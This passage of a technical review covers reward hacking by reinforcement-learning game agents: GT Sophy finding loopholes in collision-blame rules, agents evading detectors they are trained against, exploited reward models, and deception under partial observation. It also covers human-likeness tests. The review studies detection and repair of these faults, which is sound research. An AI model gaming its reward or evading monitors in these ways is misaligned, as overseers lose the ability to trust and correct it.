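| Constraints on behaviour | 28.1% | 5.7% |
| Rebalanced reward | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| Separate objectives | 41.3% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% |
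| Combined approach | 54.6% | 9.1% |

These reductions are relative, so if 21.3% of episodes involved hacking, as in the expert-labelled sample, separate objectives would lower the rate to about 12.5% and the combined approach to about 9.7%. Rebalancing the reward achieved more than three-quarters of the reduction from separate objectives with less than half the performance loss, so it may be worth trying first.

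The paper doesn't describe how it built the separate objectives or how the agents combined them, which makes the result difficult to reproduce. It also doesn't specify whether experts or the study's own detectors counted the remaining hacking. The abstract gives 54.6% as the maximum reduction in hacking, but some of the paper's results are higher. In three simulated applications, including the competitive game, hacking fell from 11.6–18.7% of episodes to 2.9–4.2%, a reduction of at least 64%.

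Adding objectives can increase reward hacking. In a separate experiment with 600 training runs, Shihab and colleagues varied how complex the reward was, how often it gave feedback and how well it matched the true objective. More complex rewards increased hacking by 9.4%, probably because each extra part gave the agent something else to exploit. The increase was smaller when the reward matched the true objective well. A good match also had the largest effect of the three factors, reducing hacking by 31.2%.

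### Costs for shaking and spinning

Separate scores can also discourage play that looks unnatural without being an exploit. Agents in 3D games often jerk from side to side or spin around to find their targets, which can unsettle human players. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) gave each habit a cost. The shaking cost is the number of switches between left and right in the last eight sideways actions, ignoring pauses, divided by seven, the largest possible number of switches. For example, the sequence left, pause, right, right, left, pause, pause, right contains three switches, so its cost is 3/7. The spinning cost is 1 each time the agent completes a full turn.

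Ho and colleagues tested the shaking and spinning costs in Banana Collector, a game where agents gain a point for each yellow banana and lose one for each blue banana. When both costs had a constant weight of 1, agents almost stopped shaking, but by the end of training they spun about as much as agents trained without any costs. The agents with constant weights also had the lowest scores. The researchers think the shaking cost dominated the reward, so the agents learned to shake less and neglected the spinning.

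Their solution was to change the weight during training. The adjusted reward is r − ΛC, where C is the sum of the two costs and

Λ = W × σ((V_avg − V_th)/h).

Here V_avg is the average score over the last ten episodes, and V_th is a target, which they suggest setting at 80% of the best score without costs. W is the maximum weight, and h controls how gradually the weight changes. While the agent plays badly, the costs have little weight. When its average score reaches the target, the weight is half its maximum, and it keeps rising if the agent improves. The agent therefore learns to play well first and to move naturally afterwards.

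Agents with the changing weight scored slightly lower than agents without costs, but they shook much less and almost never spun. They also outscored eight human players, who played 80 games in total.

The method did less well in a game where the agent has to find a hidden platform. Turning around is a good way to search, so the penalties for shaking and spinning discouraged a useful skill. Whenever the agent's score improved, the weight on these penalties rose, which discouraged the agent from looking around and lowered its score again. Both penalties fell almost to zero, so a designer who watched only them would have thought the method had succeeded.

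### Racing etiquette in Gran Turismo

A weighted sum can take a lot of work to design in a commercial game, as it did for the racing agent GT Sophy. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward with eight kinds of component, whose weights the researchers tuned by hand. The main component rewards progress along the course. With only this component, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow that car and collect reward for progress without risking a collision, so the researchers added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars.

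A bonus for overtaking could have created a new loop, in which a car repeatedly drops back and passes the same opponent. To prevent this, the agent loses as much reward for falling back as it gains for catching up. To discourage shortcuts, it gets no reward for progress while off the course, and it receives a penalty that grows with its speed there. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a later agent that still uses a weighted sum, with a penalty to stop it from bouncing off barriers to turn faster.

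Collisions were the hardest part. Human referees, called stewards, decide who is to blame for a crash using context that is difficult to put into a formula. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) explains that early agents received a penalty for every collision, including those their opponents caused, and sometimes drove too cautiously. With a very large penalty, an agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

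The team next tried to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault. They didn't have enough labelled crashes to train a model to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand. The agents found loopholes in every version that let them hit opponents without being penalised. Just over a week before a public race in July 2021, test drivers reported that the agents were pushing cars out of the way and would be disqualified for poor sportsmanship.

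For the race, the team combined a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for clearly bad collisions, such as hitting a car from behind. With the small penalty, an agent could no longer avoid a penalty by making a crash look like someone else's fault. By then the agents had also become better at driving close to other cars, so the penalty no longer made them timid. In the July event, the agents received two collision penalties and a warning, while the human drivers received one penalty.

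The result took years of adjustment, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). GT Sophy has been a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7 since November 2023.

### When a detector becomes a target

The blame rules were detectors of unfair driving, and they failed once the team trained agents against them. Any detector could fail like this if agents are trained against it. Suppose an alarm for full turns catches every boat that circles in the lagoon, and a designer adds it to the reward as a penalty. A boat might learn to collect the same targets in a figure of eight, turning left around one end and right around the other without completing a full turn in either direction. The detector's recall would drop from 100% to zero, and the training chart would show no alarms, just as it would if the boats had gone back to racing.

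Shihab and colleagues expect problems in real use, including agents that learn to evade detectors. They propose detectors that adapt along with the agent, but leave building them to future work.

A broad penalty, such as the one for any contact, is harder to evade than a precise one, but it also punishes some innocent behaviour. Designers can also keep some measures out of the reward. If the designer of the boat race penalised full turns and used coverage only as a monitor, the figure of eight would be detectable because coverage would stay at zero.

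Sony AI's team did something similar when choosing which version of GT Sophy to race. They saved policies throughout training, filtered them by lap times and collisions, and ran the best ones through a set of test scenarios. A committee then reviewed the scores and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists. The drivers' opinions were not part of the reward, so the agents could not train against them. Choosing among saved policies can still favour one that happens to fool the judges, but the selection pressure is much weaker than in training, where an agent can try a loophole thousands of times and keep whatever works.

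## Using human preferences to expose and repair a faulty reward

GT Sophy's test drivers noticed unfair driving that the hand-written blame rules had missed. People can often recognise bad play that they would struggle to define, and preference learning uses their judgments to build a reward. Viewers compare recordings of an agent, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which recording they will prefer. The agent then trains with those predictions as its reward. The comparisons can also expose an exploit, since a viewer may reject play that scores highly under the existing reward. The same comparisons provide data for correcting that reward. But a reward model only approximates viewers' preferences, so agents can exploit it too.

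### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and robot simulations. The contractors chose the clip in which better things happened, declared a tie or answered "can't tell", usually within three to five seconds. The Atari experiments used 5,500 human labels per game, each a choice or a tie. These labels covered less than 1% of what the agent did, so a reward model trained on them had to score the rest.

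The reward model gives a number to each moment of play. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of these numbers over two clips. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns the sums into a probability that a viewer will prefer the first clip:

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ is the same function as in the Craftax experiment.

If the sums are 3 and 1, the probability is σ(2), or about 0.88. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. A difference of 1 in predicted reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

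Training adjusts the network to make the viewers' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each label is −ln of the probability the model gave to the viewer's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the viewer picks the first clip and 2.13 if they pick the second. People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer and replaced each predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. This limits the loss from any label to about 3, whereas one slip on a pair whose sums differ by 10 would otherwise add 10.

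The method can teach behaviour that would be hard to write a reward for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which were collected in less than an hour.

### A Pong player that does not try to score

Christiano and colleagues normally collected labels throughout training. To see whether this was necessary, they also trained agents using only labels collected at the start. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. Their rallies could repeat the same sequence of shots forever.

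The labels covered only early play, so as the agent improved, it reached situations the labels did not cover. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part produced the endless rally. Human error was not the cause, because the labels in this experiment came from a program that compared the clips' true scores.

### When predicted reward rises and the score falls

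Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested more directly what happens when labelling stops. They trained agents on nine Atari games using preference labels and recordings of an expert player. They then froze the reward models from their best runs and used them to train new agents from scratch.

No new agent did significantly better than those trained with continuing labels, although a reward model that had fully captured a game should have made that game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and the predicted reward rose during training while the game score fell sharply.

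Part of the explanation is timing, since the models' predictions mostly agreed with the game score over 1,000 steps but matched it less closely over 25. If a reward model gives reward slightly before an agent reaches a key, for example, the agent could approach the key and back away repeatedly without ever picking it up. Preference labels also convey little about how much better one clip is than another. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a clip worth 10 points gets the same label against a clip worth 11 as against a clip worth 100.

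Developers can use the two curves to detect exploits by raising an alarm if predicted reward keeps rising while the score falls. Ibarz and colleagues could plot both curves because they still had the score they hid from the agent. Developers who use preferences because they have no trustworthy score could use fresh human labels instead. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) calls a pair of trajectories concordant if the reward ranks them in the same order as the human does. For example, predicted reward might have doubled, with the reward model giving new episodes at least a 95% chance of being preferred to old ones. A developer could then show viewers 50 pairs, each with one old and one new episode. If viewers preferred the new episode in only 20 pairs, only those 20 would be concordant, and the agent would probably be exploiting the model.

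Nobody seems to have measured how many false alarms this test would raise. Some are likely, because Ibarz and colleagues also saw scores drop temporarily while predicted reward rose in runs that later recovered. They found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued, viewers could mark an exploit down once it made up a significant share of play.

Viewers tend to see common exploits sooner than rare ones. In a full run, Ibarz and colleagues collected 6,300 labels over 500 rounds of training, each comparing two clips, so viewers saw about 25 randomly chosen clips per round. The chance that at least one of 25 clips shows an exploit is 93% if the exploit fills 10% of play, and 22% if it fills 1%.

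### Showing people play that has not happened

Developers can look for flaws in a reward model before an agent learns to exploit them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that searches for play the reward model would overrate and shows it to a person before any agent is deployed.

ReQueST first learns a simulator of the environment from recorded play, which in these experiments came from random actions. It then creates hypothetical trajectories, or queries, each by finding the trajectory τ that maximises

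J(τ) + λ ln p(τ).

Here p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the learned simulator, and λ controls how realistic the query has to be. J is the aim of the query, which can be to find play with a high predicted reward, play with a low predicted reward, play on which several copies of the reward model disagree, or play unlike anything labelled so far. The person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model trains on the labels, and the process repeats.

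The high-reward queries are meant to catch reward hacking. If the reward model gives a high reward to something bad, the search should find it, and the person can correct the label.

Reddy and colleagues tested this in a simple navigation task, where an agent has to reach a goal region on a square map and avoid a trap in the upper right. They first trained the reward model on a few recorded paths that moved up and right to the goal. The model wrongly predicted even higher rewards for going further in the same direction, so the first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner, beyond the goal. The simulated user labelled these queries neutral, and later high-reward queries were concentrated inside the goal.

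The researchers measured the model's false-positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that it classified as good, because each such error is a possible exploit. They report that ReQueST reduced this rate until the errors were rare, and that it did significantly better than two methods that asked only about play in the real training environment. They plot these rates but don't give the numbers. For unsafe states, they report that ReQueST's model recognised all of them and its agent never entered the trap, while the other methods recognised none and their agents had a failure rate of 75%.

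The task strongly favoured ReQueST. Its queries could place the agent anywhere on the map in a single jump, while agents in the other methods had to travel from the lower left corner and seldom reached the trap. The final test started agents in the upper right. When Reddy and colleagues started them from the original point instead, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. The high-reward queries may not explain ReQueST's advantage either, because removing them did not reduce the reward model's accuracy in this task, whereas removing the queries about disagreement did.

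In a game, the learned simulator is likely to be the weak point. If random play never took a boat into the lagoon, the simulator would have no data on targets reappearing there, and ReQueST might never propose circling. The search could also find flaws in the simulator instead of the reward. This happened to an agent trained inside an imitation of Doom, which learned moves that fail in the real game. Finding simulator flaws would waste a viewer's time but do little harm.

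Reddy and colleagues used only simulated users. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later tested ReQueST with human contractors in a first-person game of collecting objects. The contractors supplied both the labels and safe recordings for training the simulator. The resulting agent showed about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

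### Repairing the designer's reward

Learning a reward entirely from labels discards whatever the designer got right. The CoastRunners score, for instance, needs only a small change to stop paying for the loop. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction g to add to it:

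repaired reward(s, a, s′) = proxy reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also needs a reference policy to compare the agent with, such as a trusted policy. It works as follows.

1. Set the correction to zero everywhere and start with an empty set of preferences.
2. Train an agent on the proxy plus the current correction. In the first round, this is the proxy alone.
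3. Record k episodes of this agent and k episodes of the reference policy, and pair every episode from one with every episode from the other.
4. Ask for a preference on each of the k² pairs and add the answers to the set.
5. Fit a new correction to all the preferences collected so far.
6. Return to step 2 with the new correction. After a fixed number of rounds, output the proxy plus the last correction.

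The full algorithm has an optional branch between steps 2 and 3. It can replace the two policies with a pair that would be more informative to compare, chosen from the policies that might still be the best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with the branch, the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds if the true return is a weighted sum of known features. Their main experiments skip the branch because it is impractical with neural networks.

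The method exposes exploits in steps 3 and 4. An agent trained on the score finds the highest-scoring play it can, and a person compares it with ordinary play. If the agent's episodes rank first under the proxy but the person ranks them last, the proxy is faulty. A developer could track the share of such disagreements to detect an exploit and look for large negative corrections to locate it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues evaluate only the repair, so the precision and recall of this detection are unknown.

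### Three terms in the loss

Many corrections could make the reward agree with a viewer's preference. Suppose a boat earns 1 for each target it picks up. One boat circles six times through a group of ten targets and earns 60, while another races around the course and earns 15. The viewer prefers the race. The correction could subtract 1 for each of the 50 repeat pickups or add 50 to the race.

| | No correction | Subtract 50 from the loop | Add 50 to the race |
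|---|---|---|---|
| Return for looping | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Return for racing | 15 | 15 | 65 |
| Probability that racing is preferred | about 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Preference loss | 45 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Squared correction to the preferred episode | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |

Both repairs leave racing ahead by 5, and σ(5) is 0.993, so the preference loss cannot tell them apart. The method therefore minimises a sum of three terms:

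L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss, computed with the repaired reward. L⁺ is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over the pairs that the original proxy ranked as the viewer did, where g(τ) is the total correction over an episode. It discourages changes where the proxy seems to work. L⁻ is the average of g² over the preferred episodes in the pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. In the last row of the table, L⁻ penalizes adding 50 to the race but not subtracting 50 from the loop.

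These penalties reflect an assumption that faulty rewards usually give too much reward for bad behaviour rather than too little for good behaviour. Both weights start at 10 and shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the preferences can eventually outweigh the assumption.

The correction depends only on the current transition, so it can single out repeated pickups only if the state records which targets the boat has already hit. Otherwise, it would have to lower the reward for something else that distinguishes the loop, such as being in the lagoon.

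### Results in four environments

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used four environments from earlier work on reward hacking, with a harder layout for the tomato game.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato game | Tomatoes look watered from inside the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the ramp | Imitates a model of human driving | 361 |
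| Glucose | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Imitates a simple controller | 1,521 |
| Epidemic | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real governments' policies | 6,241 |

Among these experiments, only the tomato task resembles a game, and it is a toy grid world. A program, rather than a person, generated every label from the true reward, using the Bradley–Terry formula to add some random errors.

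The researchers compared their method with learning a reward from scratch, as Christiano and colleagues did, and with learning a correction using L_pref alone. Other baselines penalised agents for visiting different states from the reference policy, with or without learning from preferences. After two rounds of labels, the repaired reward produced better agents than every baseline in three environments, and in traffic it tied with learning from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten every baseline in all four environments, and its agents outperformed the reference policy in each.

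These results averaged three random seeds, which is few for methods this unstable. The researchers later ran six more seeds, though for fewer rounds in the three simulators. With nine seeds, the method significantly outperformed every baseline in at least one round in each environment except traffic, and no baseline significantly outperformed it after labelling began. "At least one round" is a lenient standard, because a method gets several chances to meet it. The researchers also used recordings that a developer would not have, from agents trained on the true reward, to help choose settings such as network size and learning rate for both their method and the baselines.

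The failures in the tomato game show why the reference policy matters. One baseline compared the agent's episodes only with each other. The agent headed for the sprinkler in every episode, so the labels favoured episodes in which it watered more tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward for those few tomatoes, and the agent kept going to the sprinkler and never saw the rest of the garden. When every recording shows the same exploit, such as a boat circling in a lagoon, viewers can choose the best recording but cannot indicate that they would prefer to see a race.

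Learning from scratch created a new exploit. In most of the labelled pairs, the better episode visited more tomatoes, so the reward model learned to give reward for standing on a tomato square. The true reward is given only for the first visit. After 1,800 labels, the agent had learned to stay on one tomato and collect the reward repeatedly.

The reference policy does not have to be good. Replacing it with an untrained network barely changed the results, probably because even random play reaches places that an exploiting agent avoids. But the proxy must contain some information, since the method failed to recover good play in the tomato game when a random network replaced the proxy.

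New agents usually trained successfully on the repaired rewards. In the glucose simulator, however, performance eventually worsened when training ran much longer than it had during the repair process. The repaired reward was now another frozen reward model, and longer training gave agents more time to find its remaining errors.

### When the repair stops too early

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that labels contain no errors, that viewers see every episode either policy could produce, and that they judge each episode by how far its choices fell short of the best ones available. The labels in the experiments are partly random and compare total reward, so they do not meet these conditions.

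Even if the conditions held, a policy that beats the reference could still contain exploits. Suppose the reference boat drives slowly and the repaired reward produces a boat that races well but cuts one corner illegally. A viewer might still prefer the faster boat. The proxy would also rank it higher, so L⁺ would discourage any change and the boat would keep cutting the corner. The researchers describe a similar small example, in which the method stops at an outcome that beats the reference but is not the best. A better reference policy would help, as would comparing the agent's own episodes with each other. Using half the labels for such comparisons eventually improved the result in the epidemic simulator, but it made learning less efficient or less stable elsewhere.

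Time is another obstacle to using real viewers. If a race lasts two minutes, watching both recordings in all 361 pairs would take 24 hours per round. But those pairs contain only 38 different episodes, so a viewer could watch each one once, in about 76 minutes, and rank them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test whether people can do this reliably.

A later method, from *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), collects preferences between lists of totals instead of recordings. For the boats, a question might compare 60 pickups and no progress with 10 pickups and a complete lap. Language models propose which totals to count, and the method chooses questions whose answers are uncertain, changing at most two totals at a time. In the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators, the resulting rewards ranked trajectories more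 like the true reward did than rewards that a language model wrote directly. The labels again came from the true reward or from a language model. Such questions can reveal that a designer has weighted pickups too heavily, but not a bug that affects none of the listed totals.

### What real viewers miss

Labels that a program computes from the true reward don't depend on how the play looks, and they are rarely wrong when the true rewards are far apart. In the traffic simulator, where Laidlaw and colleagues found that returns could differ by tens of thousands, Bradley–Terry noise would hardly ever reverse a label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier labels in the tomato game. Their method withstood a slight increase in noise, but its performance fell when they halved the effect of every difference in return. With that change, a pair that would have been labeled correctly 90% of the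 time is labeled correctly 75% of the time.

Real viewers make other kinds of mistakes, some of them because the clips are short. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the agent got there. This is sensible advice for judging a single shot in Pong, but a two-second clip of the boat in the lagoon would show it hitting targets, which looks like good play. No two-second clip could show that an agent was dying on purpose to replay a level. With human labels, their agent never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per second of video.

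When people compare whole episodes, a label shows which race was better but not which of its thousands of moments made it better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this added noise to their results.

Viewers also cannot judge behaviour that the video doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for excessive force from their robot tasks because force is invisible on video. In a game, the hidden information may matter more. For example, a camera that showed only what the agent sees from inside the sprinkler would show watered tomatoes even if they were dry. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that training on the judgements of people who see only part of the state can reward an agent for making its behaviour look better than it is.

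Even a viewer who sees everything may misjudge what the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes how this leads to wrong labels. For example, a viewer who overestimates how well a boat steers may prefer a clip of it heading for a narrow gap over one of it going around, even though the boat will usually crash in the gap.

Some labels are wrong because the annotator is trying to teach the agent. Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotator in Montezuma's Revenge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes exploited this by letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit.

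Preference labels also depend on annotators' attention and fatigue. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates viewers who answer partly at random, make mistakes, skip pairs, declare ties and give more weight to the end of a clip. If each step counts for 10% less than the one after it, the first step of a 25-step clip counts for 8% as much as the last, so a viewer could overlook an early crash. Ibarz and colleagues measured mistake rates of 5–10% among their human annotators. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Their full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours at the pace they assume, and an overall mistake rate doesn't show whether annotators made more mistakes as they tired.

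*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier estimates that human labellers also disagree with each other about 25% of the time, and that getting even 10% of labels wrong can significantly degrade training. If the disagreement comes from independent mistakes, each person is wrong on about 15% of pairs, and a majority vote of three people would lower the error rate to about 6%.

Majority voting among labelers does not help when they share the same misconception. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted the true reward in two sets of human preferences about a simulated robot hand. Random labels would contradict it half the time, so these viewers may have been judging something other than what the reward measures. If each label had an independent 60% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three would be wrong 65% of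 the time.

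## People judging whether play looks natural or unfair

Researchers who want game characters to be believable show viewers two clips and ask which looks more like a person playing, rather than which is better. The answers measure naturalness, and might alert a developer to an exploit that looks strange. Professional playtesters judge whether players should be able to do what the agent did. That judgment is closer to the definition of an exploit, but it requires someone who knows the game.

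### Two videos side by side

The usual test of naturalness adapts Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) replaced conversation with videos from a commercial 3D action game. In each video, a character runs across a map to one of 16 goals. Judges watched two videos side by side, chose the one they thought more likely to show a human player, explained their choice and rated how certain they were.

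Each of the 60 judges saw ten pairs of videos. Six pairs showed a person and a trained agent, and four showed two different agents. Both agents learned from the same reward, mainly for getting closer to the goal, and both reached it reliably. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the goal, while the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image. Half the judges compared people with the hybrid agent and picked the person 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other half compared people with the symbolic agent and picked the person 77% of the time.

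Judges who compared the two agents with each other tended to find the hybrid one more human-like. Those who had previously seen it alongside human players chose it 78% of the time, compared with 62% for the other judges. Devlin and colleagues suspect that what judges have just watched affects their answers. If so, a developer can't safely compare naturalness scores from different panels.

Judges can also identify human players from details unrelated to how they move. The human players had to stop their own recordings, so their characters stood still at the end. The researchers cut the last one to three seconds of these videos to remove this clue.

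### An agent built to pass

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, repeated the test with paid online judges and added a new agent. They had noticed that the two older agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly, so they gave the new agent a small penalty for each of these behaviors and let it turn by finer angles. Each judge saw six pairs, all comparing human players with the same agent.

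| Agent | Judges | Median share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% |
| New agent with penalties | 92 | 50% |

An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval for the median included 50%, and only the new agent passed. This test can miss a modest difference, because a median of 50% means only that the typical judge got three of six pairs right. If every judge had a 57% chance of being right on each pair, the typical judge would still get three right.

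All three agents reached the goal in about the same time, so the new agent's advantage came from its style, not greater skill. This makes unnatural play a less reliable sign of an exploit, because a developer could add the same penalties to an agent that cheats, and it would cheat more smoothly. For example, a boat agent that exploits its game by circling in a lagoon could do so without jerky steering.

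### The reasons judges give

Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of the judges' written explanations by the cues they mentioned. The most common cues were how smoothly the character moved, whether it seemed to be heading for a goal, and whether it responded to its surroundings, for example by collecting power-ups. Judges also mentioned collisions, compared the videos with their own play, or said they just had a feeling.

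Smoothness accounted for about 40% of the cues in descriptions of human-like play and 49% in descriptions of play that did not look human. Judges who were right more than 80% of the time were more likely to associate smooth movement with people, while less accurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly.

Judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were about equally certain when judging the two agents, but the typical judge got five out of six pairs right for the symbolic agent and only three for the new one. Experience with action games did not predict accuracy either, although Milani and colleagues expect it would in a full match, which involves much more than running to a goal.

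The question was ambiguous because it asked which video navigates more like a human would in the real world. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 judges were clearly thinking of how a player controls a character, and two of how a person moves in reality. The other 40 explanations could be read either way. One judge objected to a jump that would badly injure a real person, though players routinely make such jumps.

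People can also judge agents by playing against them. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of agent and rated them. Nine of them found the agent that combined a language model's plans with reinforcement learning the most human-like, but none of the three scored above the neutral point for human-likeness. One participant said agents felt more human when they seemed to adapt to the participant's behaviour. Such adaptation is hard to judge from a short video of a character running.

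### A suspicious door handle

In one study, people judging naturalness noticed what looks like an exploit, though the task involved a simulated robot hand, not a game. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes showing 19 people videos of the hand doing tasks such as opening a door. One conventionally trained agent opened the door in 96% of attempts, but many judges thought its movements didn't look human. One judge wrote that it was "glitching its hand through the door handle".

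Guo and colleagues describe the agent as pressing the handle with the back of its hand while pulling, without gripping it properly. This is an acceptable shortcut if the designers only want an open door, but if the hand really passed through the handle, the simulator has a bug. Developers can't tell which is the case from the judges' votes, but they can use the written comment to decide where to look. They couldn't have seen from the success rate that anything was odd.

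Newer agents are harder for human judges to detect. In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) used the same simulator and built agents that choose from short sequences of recorded human movement. Their best agent fooled 22 judges in 43% of trials, where 50% would mean the judges could only guess. Conventionally trained agents fooled them in 13–25%. The researchers ranked 25 recordings of each agent on each task by success and human-likeness and showed judges only clips from the top five, so these figures show the agents at their best.

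### Classifiers in place of judges

Human judges are too slow to check every version of an agent during training, so researchers have tried to automate the judging. In *Automatable Evaluation Method Oriented Toward Behaviour Believability for Video Games*, Tencé and Buche (2010) recorded six people and eight bots playing the shooter Unreal Tournament 2004. They summarised each player's movement in a "signature", such as how often the player turned by each of 20 angles. One way of comparing the signatures separated the people from the bots with a straight line. Another, based on the effort needed to reshape one signature into the other, mixed the two groups.

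Devlin and colleagues trained six classifiers to tell people from agents, using 100 recordings of people and 198 of agents. They labelled each recording by whether a person or an agent was playing, not by what judges thought. They then tested the classifiers on the pairs of videos their judges had seen. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the majority of judges.

| What the classifier received | Person and agent | Two agents |
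|---|---|---|
| Character's position, one moment at a time | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| Character's position, in sequence | 85.0% | 40.0% |
| Video, one frame at a time | 63.3% | 22.5% |
| Video, in sequence | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Path drawn on a map | 58.3% | 52.5% |
| Video squeezed into a single image | 71.7% | 47.5% |

The best classifiers agreed with the judges on most pairs that included a person, but none did meaningfully better than guessing when both videos showed agents. Developers need the agent-only comparison to tell whether a new version of an agent plays more naturally than the last one. The test was small, with 12 pairs that included a person and eight that didn't, though each figure averages five training runs. Devlin and colleagues recommend against using such a classifier as a reward, because agents could learn to exploit it.

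A more recent classifier does better in a more complex game. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) trained a neural network to tell people from bots in Tactical Troops, a turn-based war game. The network receives the last 250 states of a match, including maps of the units and obstacles and statistics such as damage dealt. They report an F1 of 0.92, averaged over the human and bot classes.

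That average F1 of 0.92 overstates how well the network identifies people. For people, its precision was 87% and its recall was 81%, which gives an F1 of 0.84. The F1 for bots must have been almost perfect, which is easy to achieve when nearly all the players are bots. Of the 93,195 matches, 89,667 had no human player. An earlier method had an F1 of 0.58, but its test used a separate set of 200 matches, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The bots also choose their moves largely by searching ahead, so the result may not carry over to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

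Świechowski and Ślęzak also reviewed 54 papers and described 13 obstacles to making agents human-like, several of which make detection harder too. People differ widely in skill and style, make mistakes, lose their temper, and wander off to amuse themselves, so a detector has no single pattern of human play to compare an agent with. The difficulty also depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, where random choice is a legitimate strategy, little distinguishes a person from a program.

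### Human-looking exploits and inhuman good play

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a Turing test can misjudge intelligence because people sometimes behave unintelligently and intelligent behaviour is not always human. An exploit detector that relied on human-likeness would make similar mistakes.

Świechowski and Ślęzak give an example of a likely false alarm. A bot in Tactical Troops had two units left and its opponent had one. One of the bot's own units was blocking the shot, but the bot fired anyway, killed both that unit and the enemy, and won. The win was legitimate because a player wins by eliminating all enemy units. People rarely play like this because they avoid harming their own side, so a judge looking for human play would probably flag it, much as viewers might have flagged AlphaGo's move 37.

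Exploits can also look human, because people use them too. Świechowski and Ślęzak mention a trick in the Elder Scrolls role-playing games where players put a basket over a shopkeeper's head to steal unnoticed. An agent that learned this trick from recordings of players would closely resemble a human player. The Road Runner agent that dies on purpose might also pass for one.

None of these studies labelled exploits, so nobody knows the precision or recall of human-likeness judgments for finding them. An experiment could measure both by mixing clips of known exploits with clips of honest play. One group of judges would say whether each clip looks human, another group would say whether it looks fair, and the researchers could count how many exploits each group caught.

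### Agents that help playtesters

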